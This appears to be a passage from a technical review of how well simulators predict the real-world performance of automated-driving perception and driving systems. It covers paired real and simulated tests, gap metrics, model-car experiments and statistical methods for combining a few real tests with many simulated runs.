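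The lidar on Novicki Neto's test car takes 1,024 readings per turn. At 40 metres, neighbouring readings are 25 centimetres apart, so a person half a metre wide gets about two columns of points. A dark coat reflects little laser light, so one of those columns may be missing from the real data, but the simulator will include both if it treats all clothing as equally reflective.

Rain affects each sensor differently. Drops on the windscreen blur the camera image, wet asphalt mirrors headlights, and drops or fog in the air reflect laser light from places where there is no object. To build sensor models for such conditions, the ROADVIEW research project recorded data under artificial rain at two test sites. CARISSMA, in Ingolstadt, Germany, has a longer track but lighter rain, while CEREMA can produce heavier rain at close range and also fog. Because sprinkler rain may differ from natural rain,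 Novicki Neto and colleagues measured the drop sizes at CARISSMA and compared them with those of natural rain.

Even with perfect sensor models, a gap would remain if the virtual scene lacked things that the real one contains. Krump's thesis on detecting vehicles from drones divides the reality gap into a content gap and an appearance gap. Bicycles missing from a junction belong to the content gap, and bicycles with the wrong shine belong to the appearance gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated copy of a camera recording differs from the original in overall appearance, the shape of a car, the road markings and the depiction of a road user.

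Some engineers do not simulate the sensors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, measured the errors that a perception system makes on real recordings, then inserted similar errors into the list of objects that a simulated car receives. The car's planning software might be given a pedestrian in the wrong position, or no pedestrian at all. This takes far less computing power than generating images, but the inserted errors can only resemble those in the recordings, so the method cannot reveal that a detector would fail on a scene nobody has recorded.

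### Staged scenes and their simulated copies

In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) built one traffic scene on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators, under day, night, fog and rain conditions. They ran the same mass-produced automated-driving detector on the real and simulated videos and compared its performance scores.

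Researchers did not develop the detector for the experiment, so the results concern a product that a car maker might use. Using a second simulator also helps to separate the causes of a gap. If the detector loses ten points in one simulator's fog and thirty in the other's, the twenty-point difference must come from how the simulators model fog, because the detector and the real scene are the same.

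TWICE extends the idea to more objects and sensors. The researchers drove a small electric car with a camera, a radar and a lidar through eight scenarios at CARISSMA. Three scenarios follow the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer car-safety rating programme: approaching a cyclist from behind, approaching a stationary car, and driving behind a car that brakes. In most of the others, the test car stands still while a pedestrian, cyclist, car or lorry moves away from it. The team used satellite receivers and motion sensors to record the positions of the vehicles and targets, data it needed to rebuild each run.

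The team replayed the runs in a laboratory with the same model of camera and radar, but without the lidar. It supplied simulated camera images in two ways. In direct data injection, a cable carries the images to the car's computer, bypassing the lens and image sensor. In an over-the-air test, the real camera films the simulation on a high-resolution display. For the radar, the team built a chamber that absorbs stray echoes and placed antennas opposite the radar. Equipment behind the antennas alters the radar's own wave and sends it back as if it had bounced off an object. VIVID (2024), a German-Japanese research project, developed similar tests for camera, lidar and radar.

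TWICE contains 289 runs and more than two hours of recordings. The number of runs depends on the condition:

| Condition | Runs on the track | Runs in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 | 47 |
| Night | 42 | 48 |
| Rain | 36 | 42 |
| Snow | 17 | 17 |

The team did more runs in the laboratory than on the track because they simulated the cyclist scenarios both with and without the car that towed the dummy cyclist in the track tests. Only one pair of runs shows a pedestrian in snow.

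Reway then used paired drives of this kind to define a metric called G. G compares the results of perception tests in real drives with the results of their virtual counterparts, and combines several established metrics into one number meant for regulators. Its sign gives the direction of the gap. The simplest signed gap, which illustrates the principle, is the real score minus the simulated score:

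gap = score in reality − score in simulation

A detector that scores 0.90 in real rain and 0.75 in simulated rain has a gap of +0.15 by this formula, while one that scores 0.90 and 0.95 has a gap of −0.05. G combines more than one score, but a positive value still means the system performed worse in simulation than in reality.

G was mostly positive in Reway's tests, which covered day, night and rain, so the simulated drives were usually pessimistic. This is the safer direction, because a pessimistic simulator tends to produce false alarms rather than false passes. False passes are still possible, because G was not positive in every test, and a positive value for a whole drive can hide a moment when the camera detected a cyclist only in simulation.

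The over-the-air method always gave a smaller gap than the cable. This is a little surprising, because filming a display distorted the images so much that Novicki Neto's team had to recalibrate the camera. The gap was probably smaller because the real lens and image sensor add their own noise and blur, so these don't have to be modeled. However, a display cannot match the brightness of a low sun.

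Reway concluded that developers were justified in moving daytime tests into simulation, but that bad weather still requires real drives until the weather models improve. The conclusion about bad weather is safer because the tests found a difference between real and simulated results there, while the daytime conclusion relies on their having found little difference. Reway's data match the description of TWICE, which has 40 daytime runs on the track. Even if all 40 had agreed with their simulated copies, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that fewer than about 7 per cent of such pairs disagree. The runs also repeat seven scenarios on a track 215 metres long and 15 metres wide, with far less clutter than a street.

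*DrivIng* (2026) could extend comparisons of real and simulated sensor data beyond the test track. It contains recordings from six cameras and a lidar along an 18-kilometre route through city, suburb and motorway, made by day, at dusk and at night, with about 1.2 million labelled objects. It also includes a simulated copy of the entire route. The published detector scores come from the real recordings, so detectors still need to be compared on the real and simulated versions.

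### Matching scores with different errors

*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) compared detection in real and simulated traffic scenes. The researchers, from the Dutch research institute TNO, wanted to know whether the armed forces could test image recognition on simulated data. They chose cars because real and simulated versions of the same scenes already existed.

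One set of scenes came from KITTI, a collection of videos recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates five of those videos in a game engine. The team ran two sizes of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on both versions and scored each model by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a detector classifies and locates objects.

In a scene on an urban road with a busy intersection, the larger detector scored 0.50 on both the real video and the copy, and missed about a third of the labelled vehicles in each. But it produced 1,099 false positives (detections that matched no labelled vehicle) on the real video and only 524 on the copy, so the score alone would have made the simulation look more accurate than it was.

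Some of these false positives came from the labels. The people who labelled KITTI skipped many half-hidden cars, so detections of those cars counted as false positives. In the copy, software labelled every vehicle, including some that a person could hardly see, and any the detector missed counted as errors. On a forest road, both versions had 1,413 labelled vehicles, but the detector produced 1,022 false positives on the real video and 267 on the copy. Many real objects were absent from the copy, and one real frame showed at least five cars where the copy had three.

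TNO also recorded a road junction in Eindhoven by day and night, in dry weather and rain, and built a simulated junction from aerial photographs and public data on buildings. The team placed vehicles at random, so it could compare average results but not individual vehicles. The larger detector gave these results:

| Condition | Score, real | Score, simulated | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, simulated |
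|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 | 18% | 20% |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 16% | 20% |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 | 22% | 37% |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 35% | 33% |

The real and simulated scores are closest on a rainy night, where they differ by only 0.02, but the rows above suggest that this is a coincidence. Rain at night lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.61 on the real junction but raised it slightly in the simulation, from 0.56 to 0.59. The simulated night was too hard for the detector and the simulated rain too easy, and the two errors cancelled. Validating the simulator only on rainy nights would have missed both errors. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 60 labelled real frames per condition, but the simulated night was also too hard for the smaller detector.

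### Three kinds of agreement

A developer who says that simulated and real sensor data agree may mean that the images look alike, that the detector's average scores match, or that the detector makes the same errors on the same objects, and each kind of agreement is evidence for a different claim.

Visual agreement is the easiest kind to measure. Engineers can compare two images pixel by pixel, or use a neural network trained to rate similarity roughly as a person would. In *Virtual KITTI NextGen*, Schulz, Zwick and colleagues (2025) rebuilt traffic scenes from real data and report support for the hypothesis that such a learned rating predicts how well a detector performs. If so, developers can use the rating to reject poor images early. However, a convincing image may still lack a detail, such as a reflection, that would confuse a particular network.

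Score agreement supports a claim about an overall rate, such as "this detector finds 80 per cent of pedestrians in these conditions". The detection rates that the European Commission suggests comparing are of this kind. The weakness is that the agreement holds only for the mixture of objects in the test. Suppose a team stages a scene with 20 pedestrians, five of them in dark coats, and copies it in a simulator:

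| Pedestrians | Number | Missed in real images | Missed in simulated images | Missed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coats | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other clothing | 15 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The detector finds 16 of 20 pedestrians in each version, real and simulated, so both scores are 80 per cent. But only one of the four pedestrians it misses in the real version is also missed in the simulated one. If the misses were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 pedestrians, which is about what we see. The simulation therefore gives almost no information about which pedestrians the detector will miss on the road.

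The real and simulated detection rates also stop matching when the mix of pedestrians changes. On a winter evening, half the pedestrians might wear dark coats. With real sensor data, the detector finds two of the five people in dark coats and 14 of the 15 others, so its detection rate would fall to about 67 per cent. In simulation it finds all five and 11 of the 15, so its rate would rise to about 87 per cent. A developer who validated the simulator on the first group and used it to predict the second would overestimate the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

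Object-level agreement means that the same pedestrians go undetected in the real and simulated versions of a scene. To check it, engineers need paired data that match each simulated person to a real one. Staged scenes can provide these pairs because the team records where everybody stood, but TNO's junction cannot because it was filled randomly.

Most studies measure at most one kind of agreement between simulation and reality. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94 per cent report some measurement or validation, but only 61 (26 per cent) use metrics from more than one family, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. They also warn that reporting several metrics does not establish that a flaw in the images causes a wrong test result.

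### Whether the network uses the same evidence

A network can give the right answer on a simulated image for a reason that would not apply on a real road. A steering network might compute the correct angle from the lane markings in the real image but from an odd patch of sky in the synthetic one. Its outputs agree on these two images, but could differ in a new scene without that patch. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check for mechanism parity, which means that a network relies on similar evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart.

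To find the evidence, an optimisation program searches for the smallest change to an image that shifts the network's output by about 0.1. The pixels that it has to change most are the ones that matter most to the decision. The program turns them into a map and averages the map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The distance between the real and synthetic maps is then

D = (1/256) × Σ (real cell − synthetic cell)²,

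summed over all 256 cells. A distance of zero means that the network relied on the same parts of both images to the same degree. A second version of the metric groups the cells by what they show, such as road, sky or poles, so that engineers can see which objects gained or lost influence.

The team first checked that the distance responds to a known difference. They trained one copy of a steering network to read the correct angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 images, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network, which meant comparing outputs could not distinguish them. The map for the copy that read the patch had 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance would give, and that copy's distance from the original network was about twice that of the copy that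 used the road.

The main test used 96 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. Ten image generators, neural networks that turn a labelled outline of a scene into a picture, each produced synthetic versions. The team ran three networks on them, for steering, marking the drivable area and marking lane lines, and tested whether the networks used similar evidence when their outputs were similar. If so, the rank correlation between output agreement and D would be near −1. It was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 pairs from two further scenes, all three correlations were close to zero. A learned similarity rating of the kind that Schulz and colleagues favour predicted D little better. Both findings can hold, because two networks may score equally well on average while using different evidence.

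Of 2,880 combinations of image pair, generator and network, 426 (14.8 per cent) did well on appearance and output but had a large difference in evidence. The share would have been 13.5 per cent if the two were unrelated, so combinations that did well on appearance and output were slightly more likely to have such a difference.

This result warrants caution because the synthetic outputs often did not match the real ones. On scales with a maximum of 1, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. The experiment therefore contains few cases of the problem it was designed to expose, where the outputs are nearly identical and only the evidence differs. Three of the ten generators also produced badly distorted pictures, although the correlations stayed weak when the team removed them.

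The evidence maps are uncertain too. When the maps were computed with a second method, the distances ranked the images much as before for drivable area (a correlation of 0.87), but the rankings barely agreed for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The planted-patch check worked for steering but failed for the other two networks, so the distance did not pass both tests for any network. The pairing is also a weak point. Safaei and colleagues treat the camera viewpoint in Virtual KITTI 2 as identical to KITTI's, but Fokkinga and colleagues noticed that the virtual camera seemed to tilt slightly upwards. A shifted viewpoint could move the evidence on the map without any change in how the network works.

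A large distance is a reason to examine a simulated scene or repeat it with real sensors. Safaei and colleagues do not offer the metric as a safety certificate, and a small distance removes only one of several doubts. They also retrained generators to reduce the distance and found no significant improvement over the ordinary generator. The test covers single images from one camera, without motion, radar or lidar. It takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor for the whole set, so a developer with 10,000 simulated scenes and time for a hundred track tests could use it to help choose which scenes to test.

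## The same driving tests in simulators and on real vehicles

A network that scores equally well on real and simulated images may still drive a car differently in simulation than on the road. In a closed-loop test, a small steering error moves the car sideways, so the camera sees the road from an unfamiliar angle and the next error may be larger. To find out whether a simulator evaluates a driving system correctly, researchers have to run the same drive in simulation and on a physical vehicle. Most of the evidence below comes from model cars, because crashing full-size cars repeatedly is too dangerous and expensive.

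### One search in two simulators

The same test can give different results in different simulators. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. An algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed, searching for scenarios that brought the two close together or left little time before a collision. The researchers removed buildings and shadows from the street so that scenery would not explain any difference in the results.

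They ran the search 40 times in each simulator and collected 400 collisions or near misses from each. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. The team then replayed every scenario in the other simulator.

| Simulator that produced the scenarios | Dangerous failures found | Still dangerous in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
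| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The conditions under which PeVi failed also differed between the simulators, and the only one they shared was a speed of 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues did not test a real car, so their results cannot show which simulator was more realistic. They do show that a search can find failures caused by peculiarities of the simulator it runs in, which is a reason to reproduce the failures elsewhere before redesigning the product.

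### A model car and its digital copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical vehicle with a simulator. They drove the Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car one-sixteenth of full size, on an 11-metre indoor track, and built its digital twin, a simulated copy of that particular car, camera and track. Three neural networks steered from camera images. The researchers disturbed the images with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions, and with adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network steer the wrong way. They ran each of 321 combinations of network and disturbance for one lap in simulation and one on the track.

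Without any disturbance, the steering angles in simulation and on the real track were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths differed significantly. The physical car drove less smoothly and corrected its course more often. With corrupted images, the outcome was equally severe in both settings in 165 of 285 cases, worse on the real track in 76 and worse in simulation in 44. Under adversarial attacks, the outcome was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 cases and never worse on the real track.

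The team also examined 86 laps that the simulated car had completed without a failure. The physical car failed 25 of them, so 29 per cent of the simulated passes were false. To find such cases with fewer physical tests, the researchers ran each network repeatedly on the same image with random parts switched off, and measured how much its steering varied. If they had repeated on the track only the passes with above-median variation, they would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests and missed four failures. They report this loss as 5 per cent of the 86 tests, but it is 16 per cent of the 25 real failures, which matters more to anyone relying on the passes.

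The researchers trained separate networks on simulated and real laps, so some mismatches may come from differences between the networks rather than from the simulator.

### Four set-ups for one car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, avoids that problem by using the same driving software throughout. It also adds two set-ups between pure simulation and the real world.

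| Set-up | Car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated, from the real car's position |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated obstacles added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

Infrared cameras tracked the real car 100 times a second, and the simulator kept its virtual car in the same place. In mixed reality, the software drew virtual obstacles over the camera image. For each point in the depth sensor's view, it used the shorter of the real and virtual distances. Under the European Union's definition, both set-ups with a real car and partly simulated surroundings could count as vehicle in the loop.

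The team drove a Donkey Car with two kinds of driving system. In the end-to-end system, one neural network, trained on 50 real laps, turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system grouped the depth sensor's readings into obstacles without a learned detector, then planned and followed a path around them.

Of the three courses, the easy one had two obstacles on straight sections. The hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third was in an unfamiliar room with a different track, floor and background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

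| System and course | Failures in the real world | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
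| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

In total, the car failed 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 runs in pure simulation. None of the simulated failures came from a combination of system and course that failed in the real runs, although the overall rates look similar. The simulator produced false alarms for the end-to-end system on the hard course. It produced false passes for the same system in the unfamiliar room and for the modular system on the hard course.

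Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the real world in every row. On the hard course, the modular system hit the obstacle at the same place in both settings, although it left the lane at slightly different points. With vehicle in the loop, two failures in eight was closer to the real rate than none, but the system hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different part of the track than it did in the real world.

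The researchers also compared the paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, neither turning back, the Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both finish. The track measured 4 metres by 4. For the end-to-end system on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in simulation, 3.55 metres with vehicle in the loop and 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

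Each test was run only a few times. Three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the modular system's success in the unfamiliar room is weak evidence of how often it would fail there. The complete reversals, from no failures to five out of five, are harder to attribute to chance.

### Whether the sensors or the motion caused the errors

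The researchers divide the reality gap into three parts. The actuation gap is the difference in how the simulated and real cars respond to commands, and the perception gap is the difference in their sensor data. The behaviour gap is the difference in driving that results from the other two.

The actuation gap was large. Given identical throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 3.74 metres and the real one 2.87. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, while on right turns the error was only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that the digital twin was calibrated to fit right turns and missed an asymmetry in the real steering. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these errors, as expected, because it uses a real car.

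However, correcting the motion did not correct the test results. The end-to-end system still failed all five hard runs with vehicle in the loop. The failures disappeared in mixed reality, which used the same real car and changed only the sensor data. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the fully simulated obstacle images scored 0.21 against real ones, and the mixed images scored 0.93.

A separate test on the modular system supports the same conclusion. The team bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. With this change, the car completed all eight hard runs both in simulation and in reality, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planner was sound, but obstacles showed up too late in the real sensor's data, a defect that the simulator's idealised depth readings had hidden.

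Perception therefore explains the wrong verdicts in this experiment, and actuation accounts for smaller differences in the path. The balance could differ for a full-size car. The simulator's graphics were not photorealistic, and the end-to-end network had learned only from real images, which probably exaggerated the perception gap. Low speed also made errors in the car's motion less serious. The simulated braking distance was 2 centimetres shorter than the real distance of 18 centimetres. The same proportional error for a car stopping from 100 km/h on dry asphalt would be about 5 metres.

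In mixed reality, virtual obstacles lined up less well with real ones farther away or towards the edge of the image. The drawn and real outlines had an overlap score of 0.81 out of 1 for a single obstacle at 0.4 metres, but only 0.29 for two obstacles at 1.6 metres. Mixed reality also needs a real car in a real place, so it saves less time than pure simulation and cannot produce real snow on a dry track. The researchers recommend software simulation for early tests and broad coverage, vehicle in the loop for refining control, and mixed reality where realistic sensor data matter.

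### Runs that do not repeat

The modular system failed four of eight real runs on the same course. If its true failure rate there is one half and a perfect simulator reproduces that rate, the results of one simulated run and one real run would still differ half the time. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a reality gap, and chance may explain some of the mismatches that Stocco and colleagues found with one lap in simulation and one on the real vehicle.

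Simulators can also give different results when a test is repeated, which engineers call flakiness. Saving the starting value of the random-number generator makes a traffic model repeatable, but it does not fix timing differences between programs running at the same time. In the Pro-SiVIC tests, the simulator sent sensor data every 40 milliseconds, and the pedestrian-warning software was too slow to receive it all. It lost about one message in five, leaving gaps of 80 milliseconds, in which a car at 72 km/h moves 1.6 metres.

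Borg and colleagues repeated each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result, which removed the effect of the lost messages. This suited their comparison, but it would be a poor general rule for safety evidence because a scenario that ends in a collision in 6 of 20 runs would count as safe. Reporting the proportion of failures keeps that information. Repetition also does not correct errors in the simulator's model, because a simulated car that turns too tightly will do so in all 20 runs.

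Real failures can also be hard to repeat. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. A tester at a large car maker said that some critical failures occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Tracing them can involve test teams, system owners and suppliers. None of the interviewees offered a general solution.

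### Several simulators together

A failure that appears in two simulators is more likely to be genuine if each simulator has its own faults. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues applied this idea to lane-keeping in *Two is Better Than One* (2023). They generated test roads in two general-purpose simulators, ran the driving network in each and prioritized the failures that appeared in both. They then checked how well the combined results predicted the network's failures on a digital twin of a model car.

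Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, lists the scores for agreement with the twin, where higher is better:

| Steering network | Both combined | Stronger simulator | Weaker simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Dave-2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Epoch | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The gain over the stronger simulator ranges from 0.05 to 0.16. A later method, MultiSim, searches for failures across an ensemble of simulators instead of combining the results of separate searches. Stocco reports that 99 per cent of the failures it found were valid, compared with 90 per cent for the earlier method, and 62 and 46 per cent for searches that used only one of the two simulators.

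These gains concern false alarms. A developer who wants to fix defects can sensibly start with the failures on which simulators agree. For a developer arguing that a car is safe, false passes are the greater risk, so a scenario should count as passed only if the car passes it in every simulator. In the PreScan and Pro-SiVIC experiment, 503 of the 800 scenarios were marked as dangerous in at least one simulator, but only 290 in both. Keeping only the agreed failures would discard the other 213, some of which might be real.

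Neither rule helps when the simulators share a flaw. If neither models glare, both will pass a car that fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. A digital twin is also a simulation, so agreement with one does not rule out a shared flaw. In their October 2026 mapping of the research, Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not establish that simulated results match physical outcomes.

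### What research on the gap measures

Of the 235 studies in that mapping, 179 (76 per cent) try to reduce the reality gap, for example by making images more realistic. But narrowing one difference does not guarantee that a simulated test and a real one will give the same pass or fail result. The mapping groups measurements into four families, which are sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Sixty-one studies use more than one family, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Sensor comparisons appear in 107 studies, safety outcomes such as collisions in 34, and a rate of passes, failures or human takeovers in only eight.

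To show that a change to a simulator improves its pass-or-fail results, researchers have to trace the effect from the sensor data or motion, through the car's behaviour, to the result. The effect can disappear at any stage, as when a sharper image doesn't change the steering. But even a delay of a few hundredths of a second may turn a narrow stop into a collision. It is unclear from the mapping how many studies trace the effect all the way through.

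The model-car experiment comes close to doing so. Mixed reality gave the end-to-end system more realistic images, brought its path on the hard course close to the real one, and changed the verdict there from five failures to none. But mixed reality replaced most of the simulated image with a real one, so the result does not show how similar a simulator's images must be to real ones before the verdict is right.

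Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public sets of paired tests with the full table of outcomes: passes in both settings, failures in both, false passes and false alarms. They also want routine scenarios reported separately from those close to the boundary between pass and fail, where a small error is most likely to change the result. Developers also need such pairs to combine a few real tests with many simulated ones statistically.

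### How engineers decide what a simulator is good for

The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed judge a simulator by what it is used to test. A simulator may be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. One interviewee starts from the system's requirements and asks whether a test environment can supply evidence that they are met. Exposing hardware failures and delays requires real hardware or a real vehicle.

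The model-car results support this division of work, with a qualification. When the modular system's planner received perfect obstacle positions, tests in the simulator and on the real track led to the same verdict, so a developer could use that simulator to test how the planner steers around obstacles. Such a test wouldn't show that the complete car avoids them, because it leaves out the sensor errors that caused the real failures.

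Interviewees also described a gap that the model-car experiment could not reveal. Engineers often shrink a trained network so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer, and the smaller network may behave differently. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran the driving software on the same workstation in all four set-ups, which made the comparison fair but meant that the software never ran on a vehicle's limited hardware. Developers have to test the network again after shrinking it.

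The interviewed engineers could add scenarios from road data and make their simulators more realistic, but they had no reliable way to tell when they had enough scenarios or enough realism. Two relied partly on experience where the boundary was unclear, and two others said that time and resources affected how much they tested. Seven of the nine engineers came from the researchers' own contacts, and the researchers relied on the engineers' accounts without observing their work, so the interviews cannot establish how common these practices are.

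This matters for certification because the European rules leave the manufacturer to set and justify its own tolerance. An engineer's experience may well be sound, but an assessor can check a table of paired tests more easily.

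## How much simulated runs can add to a few real tests

Engineers can use paired tests to correct a simulator's results as well as to find its errors. A developer with 200 track tests and 20,000 simulated runs can combine them into one estimate of how often the car fails. This estimate may be more precise than one based on the track tests alone. The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcome of each test. It can be large for averages and common failures, but it almost disappears for the rare failures that matter most in certification.

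### Correcting the simulator with paired tests

Suppose engineers draw 20,200 scenarios at random from a car's operational design domain, simulate all of them and repeat a random 200 on a track. In those 200 scenarios, the car fails 20 times on the track (10 per cent) and 16 times in simulation (8 per cent), so the simulated failure rate is 2 percentage points too low. In the other 20,000 simulated runs, the car fails 9 per cent of the time. The engineers add the 2 points to this rate and estimate a real failure rate of 11 per cent.

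The general form of this estimate is

estimate = β × Ḡₖ + (F̄ₙ − β × Ḡₙ).

F is a real result and G is a simulated one. F̄ₙ and Ḡₙ are their averages over the n paired tests, and Ḡₖ is the average over the k scenarios run only in simulation. The weight β sets how much the engineers rely on the simulator. With β = 1, the formula gives the simple correction above, and with β = 0 it uses only the real tests. For any fixed β, the estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator, because Ḡₖ and Ḡₙ have the same expected value and so their difference is zero on average.

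Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Prediction-powered inference uses the same formula with a machine-learning model's predictions in place of simulated results. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the adjustable weight to prediction-powered inference.

The best weight is the one that gives the estimate the lowest variance, a measure of how much it would change from one set of tests to the next. The paired tests and the simulation-only runs are separate samples, so their variances add:

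Var(estimate) = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] / n + β² Var(G) / k.

The covariance, Cov(F, G), is large when the real and simulated cars tend to fail in the same scenarios. As β changes, the expression traces a parabola, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

best β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G).

With this weight, the variance becomes

Var(estimate) = Var(F)/n × [1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²].

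Var(F)/n is the variance of the estimate from the real tests alone, and the bracket is the share that remains after adding simulation. The correlation ρ is Cov(F, G) divided by the square root of Var(F) × Var(G). It is 1 if the two results always agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose 15 of the 20 track failures in the example also occurred in simulation, leaving five false passes and one false alarm. The correlation is 0.82 and the best weight is 0.90, so the estimate becomes 10 + 0.90 × (9 − 8) = 10.9 per cent.

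For a correlation of 0.8, ρ² is 0.64, and k/(k + n) is 20,000/20,200, or 1/1.01. The variance factor is 1 − 0.64/1.01 ≈ 0.37, so the 200 real tests give about the same precision as 550 would without simulation. For a failure rate of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error narrows from ±4.2 percentage points to ±2.5.

With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 − 0.09/1.01 ≈ 0.91, so the 200 tests count for about 220. The 20,000 simulated runs therefore add as much information as about 20 more track tests, and the margin narrows only from 4.2 points to 4.0. The table shows how many real tests 200 paired tests are worth in other cases.

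| Correlation | 2,000 simulated runs | 20,000 simulated runs | Unlimited simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 | 220 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 259 | 266 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 478 | 546 | 556 |
| 0.95 | 1,114 | 1,879 | 2,051 |

Unless the correlation between simulated and real results is very high, a developer gains more from improving the simulator than from running it more often. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, with plenty of simulated results, the number of real tests needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is that correlation. A correlation of 0.8 saves about 64 per cent of the real tests. For pass-or-fail results, no unbiased method using the same simulated results can save more in large samples.

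The correlation in the formula must be calculated from individual tests. In the earlier example, where the simulator got the failure rate right but only 5 of the 20 failures matched, the correlation is 0.23. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports correlations between closed-loop simulation and real vehicles of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. But these were calculated across six versions of the driving software, so they support using the simulator to rank versions. They can't be used in the formula, because a simulator can rank versions correctly without predicting which scenarios will go wrong.

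The formula also assumes that the engineers know the best weight, but in practice they estimate it from the same few pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that their tuned method was essentially never worse than using real data alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that it can be worse in small samples. The tuned method is better only if the correlation exceeds a level that depends on the number of real measurements, n. For normally distributed results and unlimited simulation, this level is 1/√(n − 2) by the textbook formula for control variates, which is 0.35 for ten real tests and 0.07 for 200.

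### Savings measured in driving and robotics

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) applied the method to recorded drives. They rebuilt real traffic scenes in a simulator that uses a neural network to render them from new viewpoints, and compared real and simulated drives under the same driving software. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at intersections, plus 781 further simulated scenes, and 75 pairs on curved roads, plus 423 further scenes. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane.

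The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9 for both measures. For the closest distance, the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9 per cent at intersections and 69.5 per cent on curves. The 138 pairs at intersections were as informative as 807 real drives. The correlation there was 0.995, so the main limit was the number of simulated scenes. With 781 scenes, a perfect simulator could have cut the variance by only 85 per cent.

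The correlations may be this high in large part because of how the team built the scenes. Each simulated drive starts from a recording of the matching real drive and uses the same software, and the closest distance to another vehicle at an intersection depends heavily on where the other vehicles were. The correlation might be lower for new software that takes a different path through the recorded traffic. The measures are also averages over ordinary driving, not collision rates.

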